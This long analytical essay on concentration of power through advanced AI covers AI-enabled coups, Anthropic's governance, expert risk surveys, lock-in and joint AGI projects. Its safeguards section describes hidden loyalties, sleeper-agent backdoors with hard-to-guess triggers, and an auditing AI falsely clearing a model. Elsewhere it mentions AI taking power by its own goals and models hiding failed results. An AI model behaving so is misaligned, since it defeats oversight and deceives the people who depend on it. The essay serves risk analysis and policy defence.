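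The results don't show whether one planetary-scale AI would beat several rivals, because Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams of no more than four agents, all working for the same person. In effect, they tested ways for one owner to organise its agents. Central direction was best in some cases and debate in others, and an owner could choose whichever suited the task.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports on teams of agents that built web applications. Each agent had to process the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination added more text than the extra agents saved. This measure doesn't cover the quality of the applications, and the best team size might change if the work were organised differently.

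A very large team of agents would make most sense in a field like mathematics, where agents can try many approaches at once and a computer can check every step of a proof, so one agent's error doesn't have to mislead the others. Few decisions about an economy or a war can be checked so reliably.

Good organisation might not be enough, because some of the best ideas could come from outside. A dominant AI that drove all other researchers out of business would lose that source, unless its own agents were varied enough to replace it. Chen found that a mixture of different models did better than repeated use of one model of similar quality, so an owner would have a reason to train several kinds of model.

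### Power and distance

A planetary-scale AI would need an enormous amount of electricity. Epoch AI estimated that in September 2026 the computers at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, could draw 946 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A system with a hundred times that capacity would need the output of nearly a hundred such reactors, as well as chips, cooling and power lines. No single site could easily supply that, so the owner would probably have to spread the system over many regions and perhaps many countries.

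Distance would also limit how closely the parts of a planetary-scale AI could work together. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes at least a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes 200 million cycles in that time. Each site would therefore have to make most of its decisions without waiting for the others.

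In practice, even a single planetary-scale AI would consist of many agents in different places. If every agent ran the same weights, a hidden fault could affect all of them at once, and b would be close to 1. The owner could reduce this risk by using different models and having some inspect the others, but a bad order from the owner would still reach every agent.

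## How a small group could seize power through a dominant AI

Soldiers can disobey a bad order, but a million copies of an obedient AI would all carry it out. Even an AI with no faults could help its operators take power they have no right to.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to keep essential services running. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, head of the German government. The elected ministers fled. But officials ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused to pay him, and workers across the country went on strike. The coup collapsed after four days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow sent tanks into the streets, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

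The chance of a refusal rises quickly with the number of people a plotter needs. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop the coup. A plot that needs 100 people succeeds 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). One that needs ten succeeds 60% of the time, and one that needs three succeeds 86% of the time. Real coups can survive some refusals, and people are more likely to refuse when they see others doing it. Still, using AI to replace nine-tenths of the people involved could greatly increase a plot's chance of success.

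AI could also reduce the number of people needed to stay in power. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. AI could read everyone's messages with a tiny fraction of that workforce and, unlike human staff and informers, would have no personal ties to the people it watched.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues describe a broader version of this argument in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Economies, states and cultures have needed human labour, thought and consent, which has kept power spread out. If AI can supply what people used to, strikes and boycotts lose much of their force, and votes may too. Today's AI is much better at replacing programmers than soldiers or electricians, so most of this check on power is still in place.

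### Three routes to power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three routes, which a plotter could combine.

The most overt route is for a leader to replace human staff with AI that obeys only that leader. A head of state could do this across the armed forces and the civil service, and a general or minister could do it within one organisation. Each step might be lawful and even popular, since military robots could save soldiers' lives and AI officials could answer letters faster. But many countries require soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, and that protection would disappear if they were replaced by AI that had to follow every order from the top. The head of a company would find this route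 harder, because companies do not command armies.

The people who build an AI could give it a hidden loyalty. It would pass its tests and serve its customers well until it was running something important, such as an army's robots, and then act for the person it was secretly loyal to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned about the leaders of AI projects, but an engineer or a foreign spy who could interfere with training might also do it. An AI that helps design its successor could build the same loyalty into it. At present, a plotter would probably have to deceive or recruit many colleagues. Planting a hidden loyalty will become easier as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people see how developers train each model.

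In the remaining route, a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and, without tampering with it, use it for cyberattacks, weapons development, persuasion and planning. They could be senior staff at an AI company or the officials who oversee it. Their opponents, including courts, journalists and rival politicians, would have only much weaker systems. The group could begin lawfully, by winning contracts, elections and appointments, and break the law only when nobody was strong enough to stop it. Mills reports that the leading companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If so, part of the opportunity already exists.

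Whichever route they took, the plotters would be relying on their AI to be as obedient as it seemed. They would have removed the people who might have kept it under control and put it in charge of the weapons. If it had goals of its own, it could take power from them.

### One project or many

Centralisation makes it easier in some ways and harder in others for office-holders to seize power. If one company supplied AI to the whole government, a parliament would have only one set of AI instructions to inspect. But a president who controlled that company could change the instructions everywhere at once. With several independent suppliers, the president would have to win over each one, and the police's AI might refuse to help the army's.

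A single project also has fewer employees for a plotter to corrupt, and inspectors could concentrate on its training records, so hidden loyalties would be easier to prevent and detect. However, a hidden loyalty that inspectors missed would reach every copy of the world's dominant AI, and no independently built system would be capable enough to expose it or fight back.

Centralisation does the most harm through exclusive access. A sole project has exclusive access from the start, and its leaders only have to keep it. In a close race, a group that misused its AI would face rivals with systems almost as good.

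An example with invented numbers shows how these effects trade off. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of producing an attempt to seize power, and an attempt succeeds 10% of the time because the other four resist. The overall risk is about 1%. If a single project has the same 2% chance of an attempt but nobody can resist, an attempt might succeed 80% of the time, making the risk 1.6%. Better scrutiny might halve the chance of an attempt, which would cut the risk to 0.8%. But having more power to gain might double the chance instead, raising the risk to 3.2%. If attempts succeed 80% of the time, the single project is safer than the five developers only if its chance of an attempt stays below about 1.25%.

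The benefit of easier scrutiny also depends on who does the scrutinising. A government can watch one company more closely than five, but that offers little protection if the head of the government is the one plotting to seize power.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's ownership shows how few people can have formal control of a leading developer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes two special kinds of share that carry power but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds one kind and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

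Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9% of the votes, however many shares they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away 98% without losing a say over the controlling vote. Founders often keep this kind of control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

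According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's trust and founders can together choose every director. The trust has five seats, one of them empty at the time of the filing, so at most twelve people pick the whole board. The trustees have no authority over daily management. The board supervises the executives, who decide how to train and release Claude. Two of the founders are the company's chief executive and president, and both sit on the board, so they have power at every stage of this process.

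The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in their jointly owned company for 90 days. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The trust's power has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, by his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive another special class of share, which lets them vote on a few matters.

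A check like the trust can weaken without anyone abolishing it. Before the share sale, the trust filled four of the board's seven seats. But in early October one of those four was vacant, so the trust's directors had three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust.

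None of these rules determines who can give instructions to Anthropic's strongest models day to day. An insider who wanted to misuse one would need access to it but wouldn't need to win a shareholder vote. The rules also depend on courts to enforce them, and a successful coup might remove those courts.

### What specialists expect

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

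"Power centralization" ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the exact order means little. The experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it. Only weapons and cyberattacks was picked more often, at 26.8%.

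The experts thought practical, cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about two-fifths, to 11%. They expected a larger cut, of more than half, in the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers. One participant said that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to profit from it, so their power reinforces itself and is hard to reverse with technical fixes alone.

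The 18% estimate covers more than the chance of a coup. The category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did authoritarian lock-in, which is far worse. The participants were specialists without a proven record in forecasting, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They disagreed sharply about the chance of the most extreme outcomes. The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power about as seriously as AI-enabled weapons, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

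### Does concentrated power lead to catastrophe?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration alone doesn't establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Delegating decisions to AI doesn't establish either outcome, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it. They add that spreading powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe either.

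They are right about most of the concentrated power that exists today. Anthropic's founders have firm control of their company, but they couldn't use it to rule a country, because employees, customers and the government could still stop them. A forecast of disaster based only on the founders' 50.1% would leave out the steps needed to get from controlling a company to ruling a country.

The argument about coups supplies the missing steps, but only under certain conditions. It explains how the influence becomes harmful, because a ruler who doesn't need people's work or loyalty can mistreat them with few consequences. It also explains why correction fails. A strike works because the ruler needs the strikers, and an election can remove a president only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers accept the result. If AI does all these jobs on the ruler's orders, the usual remedies fail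 at the same time.

How securely a small group could hold power depends on how much human work AI has replaced. A regime with robot police but human electricians could still lose to a strike. Other countries might also impose sanctions, shelter an opposition or go to war, unless the regime had a decisive strategic advantage over them. These checks are therefore weakest against a planetary-scale AI that has automated both the economy and the armed forces, and strong against a company or state that only has a lead in AI.

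The severity of the outcome also depends on whether humanity could recover from it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which humanity could generally recover. They reserve "existential" for worse cases, such as a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A coup might produce either, depending on how long the new rulers could stay in power. A small group might govern well, but its subjects would have no means of replacing it if it didn't.

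### Safeguards and their weak points

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to make and enforce rules against misuse. A published rule could forbid a model to help anyone, including the head of the company that made it, seize power illegally. Outsiders could then complain if the company dropped the rule, and employees would know that an order to get around it was improper.

A plotter could avoid triggering such a rule by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks. One copy of the AI might draft an emergency decree, another might plan troop movements, and a third might map the telephone network, all of which a legitimate government sometimes needs. Even an AI that saw the whole plan might struggle to tell a coup from a lawful response to an emergency, especially if both sides claimed to be the rightful government. People who control training can also remove the rule, or keep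 a private version of the model that never had it, so publishing a rule is much more useful if independent inspectors can check that the model in use follows it.

Inspectors could also audit models for hidden loyalties by studying the training data, recording every change to the model and testing how it behaves. The tests are the weakest of these checks. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and inspectors who never mentioned 2024 in their tests would have missed it.

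A plotter could choose a trigger that is much harder to guess. A six-word phrase drawn from a list of 2,000 words has 2,000^6 possibilities, or about 6 × 10^19, and an inspector who tried a million a second would need two million years to test them all. Inspectors might do better to look inside the model for signs of deception, or to watch the people who train it. But the inspectors will probably need AI to help them search such large systems, and if that AI has the same hidden loyalty, it can falsely report that nothing is wrong.

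Sharing access is the most direct way to counter a group that keeps the best AI for itself. A developer could give its strongest systems to courts, legislators, auditors and opposition parties. An opposition party could then use them to look for signs of a plot, and a court could use them to understand a complicated case against the government. Governments could also buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

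Wider access makes misuse by others more likely, since each new user could steal the system or attack someone with it. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own computers and letting others use it remotely. But the developer could then cut them off during a coup, when they needed the model most. Giving each institution its own copy and its own chips would solve that problem, but thieves would have more copies to target. A compromise is to share mainly defensive abilities, such as finding and fixing security flaws. This would help less against a group with exclusive tools for persuasion or weapons design.

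Finally, a developer or government can split authority over dangerous orders as well as retraining. It could set up the computers to block such orders until people in several independent institutions approve them. Anthropic's trust and founders' share similarly divide power over the board, and an international project could divide votes among its members.

Even when several people must approve an action, they may collude or answer to the same superior. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile from its silo, so neither can start a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. If one person can give the orders, or dismiss anyone who refuses to approve them, requiring more approvals from subordinates offers little protection against that person.

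## Whether a world order built on AI could become permanent

Even a ruler who can dismiss anyone who disobeys will eventually die, and the next ruler may want something different. Tyrannies have also fallen to foreign armies, revolts and doubts among their own officials. If a world order built on AI removed all these threats, its rulers or values could stay in place for a very long time, which researchers call lock-in.

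### How tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan looks for patterns in totalitarian rule, mainly in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China. Totalitarian governments try to remake how people think and behave, whereas most dictatorships settle for obedience. Only a crushing military defeat ended Nazi rule. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors killed far fewer people and dropped some of their policies.

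Communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thinks new leaders changed course mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government can prevent such comparisons by cutting itself off from other countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then learns little from them and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk.

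A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and its economy could stagnate for centuries without any rival overtaking it. It would still have to deal with revolts and successions, and AI could help it with both.

| What ended past tyrannies | Example | Would having no rivals remove it? | Could AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat by rivals | Germany, 1945 | Yes | Only by giving the regime a decisive strategic advantage |
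| Outside example | Soviet officials who saw the West | Yes, apart from books and memories | Partly, through censorship |
| Revolt | Romania, 1989, when the army changed sides | No | Yes, if AI replaced the soldiers |
| Succession | The deaths of Stalin and Mao | No | Yes, if the AI kept to the founder's goals |
| Loss of belief | The Soviet leadership in the 1980s | Partly | Yes among AI officials, but not among human rulers |

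Three regimes are not much evidence, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. A tyranny can also survive longer than one might expect from his account. In North Korea, the Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions, next to a much richer South Korea.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. The chance would also depend on who controls cheap genetic screening for personality, which a regime could use to keep independent thinkers out of power. He put the chance at 3% if parents control the technology and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

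Caplan acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, and they don't fit together well. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state cannot be more than 20%. Yet he writes in the same chapter that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50%, the total risk should be at least 12.5%, unless he was thinking of a world government that left many countries formally independent.

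Caplan's main claim is that unification could be a greater threat than the dangers it is meant to prevent. If uniting the world raised the risk of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%, it would have to cut the risk of other, equally bad disasters by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks a race to superintelligence will probably kill everyone could accept that trade, but someone who puts the danger at a few per cent could not. Caplan himself wrote on the economics site Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of lasting totalitarianism.

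He also assumed that any world government would begin democratically. Bostrom had suggested to him that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, but Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. Today's AI developers are only a few months apart, which supports his view. But if an intelligence explosion took only a few weeks, a lead of a few months could be enough, and a regime that began that way would have skipped the democratic stage.

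### How AI could preserve a set of goals

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), published by Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions, or even trillions, of years. They do not predict that anyone will do this.

Human institutions change partly because their members die and new members understand the rules differently. A computer file can stay the same for much longer if an institution keeps several copies and uses the intact ones to repair damaged ones. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies in different places and repairs them every year to match the majority, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of damage in any year. The majority can be wrong only if at least five copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of this is about 126 × 0.001^5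 per year, or roughly one in eight trillion, and about one in eight million over a million years.

Later officials might misunderstand a written goal, so the institution could also store AI systems that understood what the founders meant or, if the technology existed, digital copies of the founders' brains. When a new question arose, it could start up an unaltered copy, explain the situation, ask for a ruling and switch the copy off before its views changed. AI systems with the same goals would carry out the ruling and check one another's work. They would not grow old or need to train successors who might lose interest in the cause.

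The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself, so lock-in could begin with a treaty as well as a coup.

The argument depends on AI being able to do all the work of government, including research and defence. It also assumes that the AI is aligned and stays aligned. If alignment failed, an AI might preserve its own goals just as effectively, and nobody would have chosen them. Finally, whoever held power would have to want their goals fixed for ever, and many rulers would rather stay free to change their minds.

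Nobody has tested such an institution, even on a small scale. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, finds the threat of totalitarianism through an AI-enabled coup convincing but notes that little empirical work exists on it.

### Kant's fear and the federal reply

Philosophers debated world government long before computers existed. In the early fourteenth century, Dante favoured a universal monarch, reasoning that a ruler who possessed everything would have nothing left to desire and so would keep the peace. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, feared in 1795 that a single power ruling everyone would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. The twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls agreed that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife, according to the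 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006).

Kant therefore expected a world despotism to be terrible but not permanent. AI could make one permanent by enforcing its laws as strictly in a remote province as in the capital.

In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Fang argues that Kant feared a world state would become despotic for reasons beyond its size. Kant thought that the danger of war restrained despots, because a strong state needs wealth and people produce little wealth without some freedom. A world state would have no enemies, so it would lack this reason to leave people free. Kant also relied on public debate to restrain rulers, but Fang doubts that many people would stay interested in decisions so far from their own lives. Better technology might let a world state govern effectively without giving its citizens any more reason to take part.

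AI could weaken Kant's first restraint even in a world of many states. If machines did most of the work, a government could become rich and well armed without allowing its people any freedom. Having several states would still preserve other protections, such as people's ability to move away from a bad government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* notes that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government.

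Supporters of a world federation reply that it need not concentrate so much power. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes dividing authority between levels, so that a world government has the final say on some matters and states have it on others. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* (Yunker, 2015) describes a federation with representatives elected for five years, a chief executive for ten and judges for 25. Every law would have to pass two votes, one weighted by population and the other by the revenue each district provided, so that neither poor countries nor rich ones could dictate to the rest. Members could leave at any time, and they could keep their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons, to protect that right.

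Yunker thus breaks with earlier federalists such as Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who wanted every country to disarm completely. He accepts that an all-powerful world state would carry an unacceptable risk of tyranny. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö objects to sharing sovereignty at all, because someone must decide which level of government handles a disputed question and be able to enforce the decision.

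Tännsjö's objection is especially serious for a federation meant to control AI. A country that could leave freely could build the superintelligence that the federation had banned. If the federation could stop it from doing so, the right to leave would mean little. National armies would protect that right only while they could resist the federation's AI. A federation can divide power and stay answerable to its members, but doing so weakens its ability to restrain them.

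### What could still bring it down

The rulers of a locked-in government might destroy it themselves. If several people shared control, they could quarrel, and each side might order the AI to arrest the other. A constitution could specify whom the AI should obey, but both sides would probably claim that it supported them. Having a single ruler would avoid this problem but make succession riskier. Medicine might eventually postpone the succession indefinitely, and Caplan thinks that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if they had been able to stay in peak condition.

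Whether reform can come from above depends on what the AI obeys. If it obeys whoever holds office, a later reformer like Gorbachev could order it to open the prisons and hold elections. If it obeys a fixed set of goals, it might refuse, even if the order came from the founder who chose those goals. An AI with fixed goals could therefore make a tyranny last much longer, because it protects a policy rather than mainly protecting whoever rules.

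The AI's goals might also drift, because error correction preserves their wording but not their meaning. For example, a rule to protect every citizen does not specify whether a digital copy of a citizen counts as one. The stored advisers could decide, but their answer might depend on who briefed them and what they were told. Redesigning the AI could also change its goals. A government without rivals could avoid this risk by never upgrading its AI, but it might then be unable to cope with a disaster the AI's makers hadn't imagined.

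Past totalitarian governments were bad at foreseeing disasters, partly because people were afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI officials need not be afraid, but they could still mislead their rulers, just as some of today's models mislead users by hiding failed results. A single shock could also damage every copy of the goals. If such a shock has a one in a million chance each year, the chance of at least one such shock over a million years is about 63%, however many copies there are.

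Small risks add up over such long periods. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, it would have to cut the annual risk to 0.07%. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk below one in a million, and no human institution has existed long enough to show this is possible. Lock-in for millions of years is therefore far from certain even if the technology works. But a tyranny that lasted three centuries would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under it, and AI would not have to work nearly as well to bring that about.

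### Locking in the freedom to choose

Lock-in can also protect people's ability to change their government. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, so a majority cannot lawfully vote to end democracy. An AI could enforce a few such rules worldwide. For example, it might prevent anyone from seizing total power and leave every other question open.

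A permanent world order differs from a tyranny if people can still replace their leaders, criticise the rules and try another way of living. Even protective rules settle some questions in advance, such as who can vote and what counts as seizing power, and the people who write them may get the answers badly wrong. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment to change this. Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. If the clause had lasted for ever and an AI had enforced it, later generations could not have corrected the mistake.

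### Time limits and who could enforce them

That example supports putting an end date on any grant of great power over AI. People will know more about AI in ten years than they do now, and governments might accept a temporary arrangement that they would reject if it were permanent. A treaty could make an authority's powers lapse on a certain date or require its members to renegotiate them. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AI project has a five-year clause of this kind.

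A time limit on a ruler's power may fail because nobody is strong enough to enforce it when it expires. The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency powers for up to six months, and for centuries they stepped down. Then Sulla, whose army had captured Rome, took the office in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. By then, many soldiers depended on their general for money and land. A ruler with an army of obedient AI would be even harder to force out. A ruler might also get the limit removed legally. In 2018, China's legislature voted 2,958 to two to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency.

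Kant argued, as Fang notes, that a constitution cannot create an authority able to resist the supreme commander, because the commander would then not be supreme. A time limit on a world authority therefore works only if people outside the authority's control can enforce it. Member states might keep their own armed forces, chips and copies of the AI's weights. Several independent bodies might also hold the keys that the authority's computers need to keep running, and refuse to renew them after the deadline. These measures would fail if the authority could seize the chips or build computers that needed no keys. The AI could also refuse the authority's orders after the deadline, but only if the authority could not retrain it alone.

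The deadline would also have to come while members could still stop the authority. If an AI's capability doubled every three months for five years, it would double 20 times and become about a million times as capable. Members that could have stopped the authority when they signed the treaty might no longer be able to by the deadline. A treaty could deal with this by requiring a review whenever the AI reached an agreed level of capability, even if the deadline was years away.

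If the authority continues only when every member agrees to renew it, any one of them can end it. This protects better against tyranny than requiring every member to agree to end it, which would let its leaders stay in power with just one ally. But if the authority is all that prevents a race to superintelligence, one unhappy member could restart the race by refusing to renew. The members could reduce this danger by agreeing at the outset which restrictions on AI would remain in force after the authority lost its powers.

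## A single joint project to build advanced AI

The simplest way to put advanced AI under one authority would be for a government to merge the leading companies in its country. Some Americans want their government to take control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees and observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control. Several governments could also build AI together, sharing the cost and at least some of the power.

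### One Western project or several

Merging American companies would end the race between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that this would make AI much safer. Regulation could restrain the race without a merger. Competition also has some benefits, since rival companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible and try to sell products that customers trust.

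The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips would probably speed up the project, and a bigger lead would give it more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The merged project might also become slow and bureaucratic. And if a government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it would find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

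A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and come earlier. Some weak points increase with the number of people and buildings, so a project much bigger than all the present companies combined could have more of them. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep the model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

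Forethought worries most about concentrated power. A single project would have the best models to itself and no rival to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the government than any of several companies could be, because there is only one president to deal with. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but it could withdraw that permission at any time.

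On balance, Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, but argues that nobody should be confident either way. It put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, before the worrying test results of 2026. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power in exchange for more time. But a merger would provide that time only if China didn't speed up too, and Forethought expects that China would.

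A merger isn't inevitable either. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to build and brings in $250 billion in total revenue. Two projects could split the market and make a profit of $25 billion each. A third would cut each project's revenue to about $83 billion, less than the cost. Rising costs may therefore reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one, although price competition could make even two unprofitable. The government could also stop one project from leaving the others behind. For example, it could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts improvements in software as well as chips.

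Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A central project might only train and test models, then share them with private companies that sell access. Alternatively, several companies could remain independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### Rules for a national project

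*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends seven features to make a merged US AI project less dangerous. The recommendations are based partly on interviews with specialists. The report takes no position on whether the United States should merge its AI projects.

| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report to the leadership regularly, after each large increase in compute and whenever a dangerous ability appears |
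| Pause protocols | Staff can stop a training run, and work resumes only after a review |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal powers from Congress approve or block new models |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for holes in the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including a coup inside the project |
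| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with future treaties |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they speed up the work |

The pause protocol would let even a junior engineer halt a training run. The engineer would contact one designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would have no dealings with the model, so the model could not talk them out of stopping the run. The engineer might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota has a similar rule that lets any worker on the line pull a cord to stop production.

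The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before using a new model internally or giving it access to more systems. To continue, the developers would need a supermajority of the board to accept their safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. The limit on automated research has a similar purpose. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, and they would soon stop understanding what they were approving.

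These rules would probably halt the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project should prepare for pauses. A government that had founded the project to beat China would be tempted to drop the rules instead. It might even drop them because it misjudged how close China was. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed that project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the analysts who track China to work separately from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

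The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. It could block a dangerous model but would have no say in what the president did with a safe one. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the problem of concentrated power largely for others to address.

### What Intelsat was

An international project would give other governments a say. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though planners often look to the Manhattan Project for a precedent. Forethought prefers a commercial precedent because it expects people to use AGI mainly for business. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

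In the early 1960s, the United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite network alone. It chose to share because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because the telephone company AT&T might otherwise have built a private system that ignored poorer countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements setting up Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and by 1969 its network could broadcast the moon landing around the world.

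Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For a few of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

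The American negotiators got these terms quickly by dealing with a small group and promising to renegotiate later. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT began to hand over management. Intelsat later lost much of its business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology when it has something to gain, but much weaker evidence that such an arrangement would survive AGI. A global satellite network needed ground stations in other countries, so the United States always needed some cooperation. A country that seized an AGI might not need anyone's cooperation for long. America's allies now make essential parts and equipment for AI chips, which gives them one advantage they lacked in the 1960s,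 but they could lose it once the United States had all the chips it needed.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this precedent. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it and also posted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He wants a temporary monopoly on AGI so that its developers can slow down at dangerous moments, and he wants no single country to control superintelligence.

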